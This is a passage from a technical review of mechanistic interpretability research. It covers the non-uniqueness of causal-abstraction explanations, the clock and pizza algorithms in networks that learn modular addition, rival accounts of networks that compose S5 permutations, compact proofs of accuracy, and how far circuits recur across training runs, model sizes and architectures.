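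Sutter and colleagues also tested the maps on a small perceptron that takes four vectors and decides whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?" Linear maps could find the intermediate answers in the early layers but did much less well in the third layer. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of the intermediate answers depended on the choice of map. But for an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, every kind of map stayed at about 50%. The researchers think the maps they trained were too small for that algorithm.

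### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The most direct response to the theorem is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Linear maps can't act as arbitrary lookup tables, and in the 410-million-weight model their IIA rose during training along with the model's performance, as a useful test's score should. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. Models may also represent some variables nonlinearly. Earlier researchers found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

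Researchers once had a similar argument about how complicated a probe should be, and never agreed. A complicated probe may memorise the answers, while a simple one may miss information that is there. Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty here and recommend choosing case by case.

Even a good restriction wouldn't guarantee a unique answer, since the 159 alignments in the XOR network used only individual neurons and groups of them, with no learned map. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either, because many candidates are equally simple and it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation for having one more node.

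They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every component. IIA only tests the neurons the researcher has matched to a variable. Under the stricter requirement, someone who says that the OR value is in one neuron would also have to say what the other neuron that fits is doing, and intervene on each unused part to justify leaving it out. Causal scrubbing already does something like this when it resamples everything a hypothesis leaves out. The requirement would turn some rival explanations into parts of a larger one, in which both neurons carry the value. It would also block the present form of the proof by Sutter and colleagues, which needs a spare neuron in each layer to preserve information about the input, though someone might still find a proof that doesn't need one.

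Tests on new kinds of input are better at exposing an empty explanation. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of those names, the IIA was low. The map had learned what to do with particular names, not how the model handles names in general. Ordinary held-out data would not have exposed this, because the maps did well on new sentences with familiar names. The test cases have to differ from the training data in a way that should not matter if the proposed algorithm is right.

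Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a more general version of this idea. They favour explanations that succeed on data nobody had when proposing them, and explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures how complex the explanation is. An unrestricted map does badly by this standard. It is enormously complex, and if the network had behaved differently under a swap, the researcher could have changed one entry in the map and kept the same algorithm. A perfect score is poor evidence for an algorithm if its rivals could have had the same score.

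In the smallest networks, though, a researcher can run out of new inputs to test. XOR has only four possible inputs, and after trying every pair of them, the researcher can only test new interventions, such as swapping several values at once or setting a neuron to a value it never normally has. These interventions can distinguish between some rival explanations, but others predict the same results.

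Researchers could also stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use both. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Wu and colleagues used a similar argument in 2024 to defend distributed alignment search against the claim that it creates illusions.

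This is a reasonable standard for many purposes, because the choice between two descriptions matters little if they predict the same result for every intervention anyone cares about. But each description has to pass tests of prediction and control on new cases, which the lookup-table maps did not. And a researcher who accepts both descriptions can't say that the network uses one algorithm and not the other.

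A claim about which algorithm a circuit runs is easier to defend when it compares named rivals. The researcher fixes a simple map in advance, finds a swap for which the rival algorithms would produce different outputs, and checks which output the model gives. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they inverted the position signal from the S-inhibition heads but kept the name correct. The model then favoured the wrong name, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those heads only pass on a name. The experiment rules out that account but doesn't show that theirs is the only one left.

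## Networks trained on modular arithmetic

Researchers have come closest to supporting a claim about a network's algorithm in the case of modular addition. They can test every input, the mathematics is well understood, and several groups have examined similar networks and checked one another's accounts. The network has to add two numbers $a$ and $b$, both below $p$, modulo $p$. Clock hours work the same way with $p = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

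Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs for $p = 113$. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

### Addition on a circle

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places each number on a circle. A whole number $k$, the frequency, sets the spacing. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$. Write $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for the angles of $a$, $b$ and a candidate answer $c$. The network then works in three steps:

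1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these values using the identities
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$
3. For each candidate answer, the output weights compute
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

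Since $\alpha+\beta-\gamma = w_k(a+b-c)$, the last value reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network computes this value at several frequencies and adds the results to get the logit of $c$.

Take $p = 7$ and the sum 5 + 4, which leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1 the numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. In the first identity this is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. The candidates then score as follows:

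| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. The extra frequencies matter more when $p$ is large. When $p = 113$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

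### What each kind of evidence adds

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. These ablations show that the network depends on those frequencies and on little else. But the researchers had to choose waves as the components to ablate, and the results don't show which formula the network uses, because a different formula could use the same waves.

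The network's weights and activations were a reason to describe its computation in terms of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a significant size in the embedding, whereas an arbitrary code for the numbers would have been spread over all 56. The attention patterns and neuron activations were also periodic.

The weights also helped check the formula. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations along these directions and compared them with $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, the values that step 2 should produce. These values explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the measurements. Projecting the activations onto the ten directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

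In a stricter test, they replaced activations with values calculated from formulas. A short polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency approximated 433 of the 512 neurons well, and substituting it raised the loss by only 3%. When they kept only the parts of the polynomials that correspond to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, the loss fell by 77%. Substitution is stricter than ablation because it fails if the formula is wrong in a way that matters, while ablation shows only that the network needs the removed part, whatever that part computes. The fall in loss is also a mild warning that the description is incomplete, since a complete one would perform the same as the network.

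Nanda and colleagues then followed the algorithm through training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network can answer from memory. For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected from memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes, the training and test losses hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was replacing its memorised answers to the training pairs with the algorithm. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as what remained of the memorised solution disappeared.

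An ablation of the finished network couldn't have revealed this replacement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the measures are limited because researchers usually derive them from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when grokking would happen. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) further developed the idea of two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. It correctly predicted that some trained networks would go back to memorising if training continued on fewer examples, and that others would generalise only partly.

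### A second algorithm on the same circle

The clock algorithm, as later researchers call it, has to multiply values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$. Attention can do this because a head multiplies an attention weight by a value and both can depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without that ability by training one-layer transformers with $p = 59$, some with ordinary attention and some that always gave both numbers equal attention. Both kinds learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy.

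With constant attention, the network can only add the two points on the circle, which amounts to taking their midpoint:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half of $w_k(a+b)$. The MLP layer can double that angle using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. Each neuron outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU), so adding the outputs of two neurons whose inputs have opposite signs gives an absolute value. The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used more complicated versions of this calculation. Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza algorithm because the midpoints fall inside the circle and the lines divide it into slices. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes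 the pizza algorithm as adding vectors, whereas the clock algorithm adds angles.

The two algorithms give slightly different logits:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

With $p = 7$ and frequency 1, the clock gives 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 the same logits. The pizza multiplies these logits by 0.90 for the first sum and by 0.22 for the second, so the right answer leads by 0.34 in the first case and by 0.08 in the second. On the circle, 6 and 3 are nearly opposite, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. A pizza network needs other frequencies to handle such pairs.

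Zhong and colleagues compared one network of each kind:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the logit's gradients for the two inputs (the pizza predicts 100%) | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$, as a share of its overall spread (low for the pizza) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

*The Clock and the Pizza* also tests networks by keeping only one circle of the embedding at a time. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. With only its largest circle, this network had an accuracy of 32.8% and failed at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts.

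The ablations by Nanda and colleagues would probably not have shown that a network used the pizza algorithm rather than the clock. A pizza network also depends on a few frequencies. Keeping only the terms in $w_k(a+b)$, as in the restricted loss calculation, would average out the factor that depends on $a-b$ and leave the clock formula. The loss might even fall, because the pairs with the weakest logits would gain the most. To tell the two algorithms apart, a researcher has to compare pairs with the same sum but different distances between the two numbers.

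Zhong and colleagues accept that networks like the original one, which had ordinary attention, use the clock, so this doesn't overturn the original account. But circular embeddings and perfect accuracy are no longer enough to identify the algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and ordinary attention, they found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks made the transition at a higher share. Some networks seemed to use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

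Many of their networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left them for future study.

### Attempts to unite the clock and the pizza

Neither account fully explains how individual neurons produce the required waves. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, relate an answer that Yip and colleagues had published the same year. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who defended subspace patching.) Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, a shift in where its wave starts. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ again standing for the angles of $a$, $b$ and $c$,

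$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,\text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\alpha+\phi)+\cos(\beta+\phi)\big]\,d\phi \ \propto\ \left|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The right-hand side is the pizza formula. A network has a limited number of neurons, so it adds up a limited number of phases, the way one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Yip and colleagues used this approximation to compute bounds on a network's error.

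*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why training would produce neurons of this kind. In a simplified calculation, the gradient pushes each neuron's output weights towards a wave with twice the phase of its input weights, which is the $2\phi$ in the integral. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but when the neurons' phases are evenly spread, the noise cancels in their combined output.

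*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both algorithms as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number from 0 to 14. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, but a neuron can still group numbers approximately. At frequency 15, adding 4 to a number moves it once round the circle and only 1/59 of a turn further, so a neuron that responds strongly to $a$ also responds strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. Neurons at other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer belongs to the favoured group at every frequency. The paper finds this pattern in a clock network and in one of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained.

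This account and the distinction between clock and pizza can both be right. Grouping the numbers explains why several frequencies are enough to single out the answer, whichever way the network combines its inputs. It doesn't explain why a pizza network has weaker logits for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4. To predict which sums will fail first after damage to the network, a researcher still needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza method.

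### Two accounts of one shuffling network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Unlike in addition, the order of the shuffles can change the result. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock to such tasks. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. They proposed that the network works in three steps:

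1. It looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate $c$, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the clock formula again up to a factor.

Ablations supported the account in a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the directions for the more important representation of $ab$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing those for $a$ and $b$ separately made no difference. Replacing the neurons' activations with entries of the matrix $\rho(ab)$ lowered the loss.

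In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron's inputs take only a few distinct values. Each value corresponds to a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all shuffles that move a given card to a given position.

Suppose a neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on that position. The second shuffle moves the card in some position to position 5, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on that position. If the two positions match, the values cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If the total is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out card 1 in position 5. ReLU also turns a negative total into zero,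 so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. With neurons for all 25 combinations of card and position, the network can identify the final shuffle by elimination.

To test this, Stander and colleagues altered 128 trained networks in ways that should break the cancellation or leave it alone:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
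| Exchange the embeddings of the two shuffles | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The absolute value makes each neuron fire for negative totals too, so it can separate matches from mismatches without a partner, and the loss falls more than a million-fold. Stander and colleagues say that the matrix account doesn't predict this drop. They also found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from one representation in which the matrices are single numbers. They accept the earlier evidence about logits but think it has another cause. If a network counts how many cosets two shuffles share, its logits will correlate with the traces anyway.

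Wu and colleagues re-examined the same kind of network and found that both groups had described its neurons correctly. Every network they looked at had neurons that each both used a single representation and took constant values on cosets. Neither group had worked out how the neurons fit together.

The missing structure is a small set $\mathcal{B}$ of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. For one representation of $S_5$ with four-dimensional matrices, known as the standard one, these are five evenly spaced vectors, and every shuffle moves them onto one another. The network has a neuron (or several that act as one) for each ordered pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$. For inputs $x$ and $y$ and a candidate answer $z$, these neurons together contribute

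$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\ \text{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

to the logit of $z$, where $a$ is here a fixed vector that all these neurons share. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the shuffle that changes nothing, and $b^{\top}\rho\,b'$ is just the similarity between $b$ and $b'$. That similarity is high only when $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector, and then the ReLU factor is zero. So the right answer avoids the large subtractions that lower the logits of wrong ones.

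This account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of $S_5$ far more often than its other four-dimensional representation, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard one needs a set of five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions from Stander and colleagues on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although contrary results would have been strong evidence against it.

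### Turning an explanation into a proof

A wrong explanation can pass those intervention tests. Compact proofs instead test whether an explanation helps a computer program prove that the network is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Better understanding led to shorter proofs, and a looser bound on accuracy was a sign of a less faithful explanation.

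Anyone can prove the accuracy of a small network by testing every input, which needs no understanding at all. For $S_5$ that means 14,400 pairs of shuffles. An explanation should make it possible to skip most of this work. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and proceeds as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
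2. For each pair of inputs, find the smallest amount by which the idealised network's right answer could lead.
3. Find the largest amount by which the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the reduction. Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

If the correct answer leads by 5.0 in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3.0, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6.0, the pair doesn't count, even though the real network may well get it right. Because the program compares the idealised network with the real weights, a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't inflate the result.

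The proof is faster than testing every pair because it uses symmetry. According to Wu and colleagues, the idealised network's logits depend only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so its outputs on one pair determine its outputs on all 14,400. For $m$ neurons and a group of $|G|$ operations, testing every pair takes time proportional to $m|G|^3$, while the proof takes time proportional to $m|G|^2$.

For 100 networks trained on $S_5$, testing every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds and confirmed 100% accuracy. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it gave no guarantee for about half of the 100. A program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network.

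When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good bound, they found that many departed from their account. In some, for instance, the neurons did not share a single vector $a$. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the account in one of two ways. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, though the researchers identified the departures only after seeing where their proofs had failed. All 100 networks had fitted the two earlier descriptions of single neurons, so those descriptions did not reveal these departures.

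A guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because it may result from how the explanation was translated into a program. The program must use the worst case for any detail the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They regard proofs and interventions as complementary, since a tight bound strongly supports an explanation and a failed intervention is strong evidence against it. Even with a tight bound, a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

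The method has so far worked only on very small networks. The transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* had one layer, no MLP and no LayerNorm. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors that follow no pattern. Suppose 100 neurons each differ from the explanation by 0.01. If the errors are random, their sum will typically be around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 1.0. Each further layer can magnify that allowance, until the guarantee is too loose to be useful even for a network that the researchers understand well. The paper suggests replacing strict guarantees with estimates for the typical case, which might scale better.

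## Whether circuits recur across training runs, architectures and sizes

Networks with the same design and task can still differ inside, as the card-shuffling networks did. A claim that a circuit is general covers much more varied networks, with other training data, other designs and many more weights. To test such a claim, a researcher first has to decide what would count as the same circuit in another model.

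### What "the same circuit" could mean

We can't match circuits across models by head number. Exchanging the weights of head 3 and head 7 in a layer leaves the sum of their outputs unchanged, so training doesn't favor either number for a given job. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five other ways two models may correspond.

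| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component in each does the same job | Both have heads that copy a name into the prediction |
| Positional | The component sits at the same layer or relative depth | Both have these heads three quarters of the way through the network |
| Developmental | The component appears at the same point in training | Both acquire it after about 2 billion tokens |
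| Relational | The component interacts with others in the same way | In both, earlier heads steer the copying heads through their queries |
| Configurational | The weights or activations have the same geometry | Both place numbers on a circle |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum and the other four axes as additional evidence. Two models can match on one axis and differ on another. For instance, the clock and pizza networks both place numbers on a circle but combine them differently.

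To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, each trained from nine different seeds. In all four sizes, this kind of attention rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model and seed explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' depth was less predictable. Even among seeds of the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not remove any, so the study does not show whether they serve the same function.

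### The same model trained again

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how often a head in one training run has a counterpart in another. They trained 26 kinds of model with 7 to 124 million weights, repeating the training 50 times for most kinds and five times for those the size of GPT-2 small. For a head $i$ in one run, they compared its attention pattern $A_i(p)$ on each prompt $p$ with the pattern of every head $j$ in the same layer of another run $n$. They kept the best match and averaged over the other $N-1$ runs:

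$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_i(p),\,A_j^{(n)}(p)\big)$$

A score of 1 means every other run has a head with the same attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the output. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle. In the deeper layers, heads with low scores tended to matter more to the model than others in the same layer. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made the runs considerably more alike.

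Part of the dip may come from how the score works. Middle-layer heads are also the least alike within a single network, so each has fewer near-duplicates to match with in another run. But circuit researchers write about heads with distinctive roles, such as the induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, which are in layers 5 to 8 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

Networks from different training runs may carry the same information even when their parts differ. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for a small set of directions in a layer, called a core, that a network needs for a task. The method collects the layer's activations in a matrix $H$ and the gradients of the task's outputs in a matrix $J$. The leading directions of $HJ^{\top}$ are those along which the activations vary a lot and the output is sensitive to changes. The core is sufficient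 if the network still does the task when everything else is removed from the layer, and necessary if removing the core reduces performance to about chance.

In the simplest test, three one-layer transformers with different seeds learned to predict sequences of four symbols in which each symbol's probability depends only on the one before. In each network, a core of three of the layer's 64 dimensions was both necessary and sufficient. The three cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their overlaps were 0.02 to 0.04, where identical cores would score 1 and random cores of that size would average about 0.05. Yet after a linear change of coordinates, the values in one core matched those in another with a correlation of about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule to how these values change from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, which determine how such a system evolves,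 closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences.

This agreement is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it may appear. A network needs only three dimensions to tell four symbols apart, and almost any two codes for the same four symbols are related by a linear change of coordinates. The fitted rule describes how the symbols follow one another in the data, so nearly any code that distinguishes them would produce the same eigenvalues. The experiment still shows that the networks store the necessary information in different directions, and that comparing only those directions would have missed what the networks share.

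Modular addition allows more solutions. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. All three developed rotations, as the circle account predicts, but the frequencies differed with the seed.

Language tasks show similar variation between runs, as He and colleagues found for IOI. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), six copies of a 51-million-weight model, trained from different seeds, learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, but each used different heads. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while ablating four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

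### Longer training and larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, completing a date with a later year, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. At each checkpoint they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

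Judged by their behaviour, models of different sizes, up to 12 billion weights, learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned IOI. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, which may explain the shared timing. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills needed most often in their data.

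Some heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-weight model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which raises the score of "12" after "11", but it lost that role towards the end of training as head 11.0 took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable. A list of the circuit's heads that was accurate at 20 billion tokens could therefore have been wrong by the end of training.

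Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. They divided the IOI circuit into three steps (detecting the repeated name, S-inhibition and name moving) and used path patching to measure how much of each step the expected heads accounted for in models of 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Those heads generally accounted for more than 50% of a step's effect, and for more than 70% in the name-moving step. These shares stayed fairly steady even when individual heads swapped roles.

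Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-weight model did not use duplicate token heads. In the last step, name movers work alongside copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that the model already favours if it appears earlier in the text. In GPT-2 small these heads are the negative name movers, which hurt performance, but in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which improves performance. So a component can do the same operation in two models and have opposite effects on the task.

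These results are good evidence that the main steps recur within the Pythia family, but weaker evidence that nothing else is involved, because a share of 50% leaves half of the effect to other components. The researchers counted only heads that passed a test for the expected role, so a different method running alongside would appear only as part of the unexplained share. Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and the number of components of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms.

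### Different kinds of attention

The Pythia models share a design as well as their data. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three of them with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage. The last column, added here, gives the number of query heads that depend on the keys and values that one ablation disrupts.

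| Model | IOI | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts | Query heads per ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in very few heads, and that this matters more than model size. If so, large models might be easier to analyse than researchers assume, since most deployed frontier models share keys and values in a similar way.

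The last column weakens that conclusion. An ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts six query heads, half of those in the layer, while an ablation in Pythia removes one. Counted in query heads, the Qwen2.5 models need six or seven for IOI and the Pythia models need two to five. On repeated sequences, six ablations in the two larger Qwen2.5 models could affect as many as 36 or 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. Only factual recall still shows a large difference, and the paper's figures for the smallest Qwen2.5 model on that task are inconsistent, with one ablation in a table and eight in the text.

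The single important head may also not be specific to one task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, it is in the first layer for both IOI and factual recall. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "universal heads" in similar positions across several Llama and Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Ablating them harms performance on many tasks and often makes the model produce repetitive or degenerate text. Venkatesh's control for IOI was a random head from a middle layer, so it can't show whether the effect of ablating a first-layer head is specific to that task.

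Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. To isolate the effect of attention, someone would have to train models that differ only in whether heads share keys and values.

### The same task in three model families

Counting heads doesn't show whether they do the same jobs. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the head types of the original IOI circuit in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion weights per token. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights in total, but it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the MLP blocks in a layer (8 of 64 in OLMoE). All three models scored the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of 500 IOI prompts, with logit differences of 3.6 to 4.0.

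Xu chose heads of each type by where they attend. Name movers, for example, had to attend from the last token mainly to the right name. Xu then mean-ablated each group. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
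| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head is different in each model. The large effect of ablating previous token heads in Pythia doesn't seem to be general damage, because ablating the same heads did not hurt its performance on the later-year task. Random heads from the same layers also served as a control, with ten draws for each set of name movers and S-inhibition heads. In OLMoE, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, so the 18-point drop from ablating its name movers is specific to them. In OLMo, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, more than half of the apparent name mover effect.

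The three models look more alike when judged by logit difference. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left the top prediction almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore matter in all three models, but the models differ in whether ablating them changes the top prediction or only reduces its lead. OLMoE's top prediction is also a poor measure of how it chooses between the names, because on about 41% of prompts it was neither name. The 26-point gain from ablating its previous token heads must come almost entirely from those prompts, since the model already preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of all prompts.

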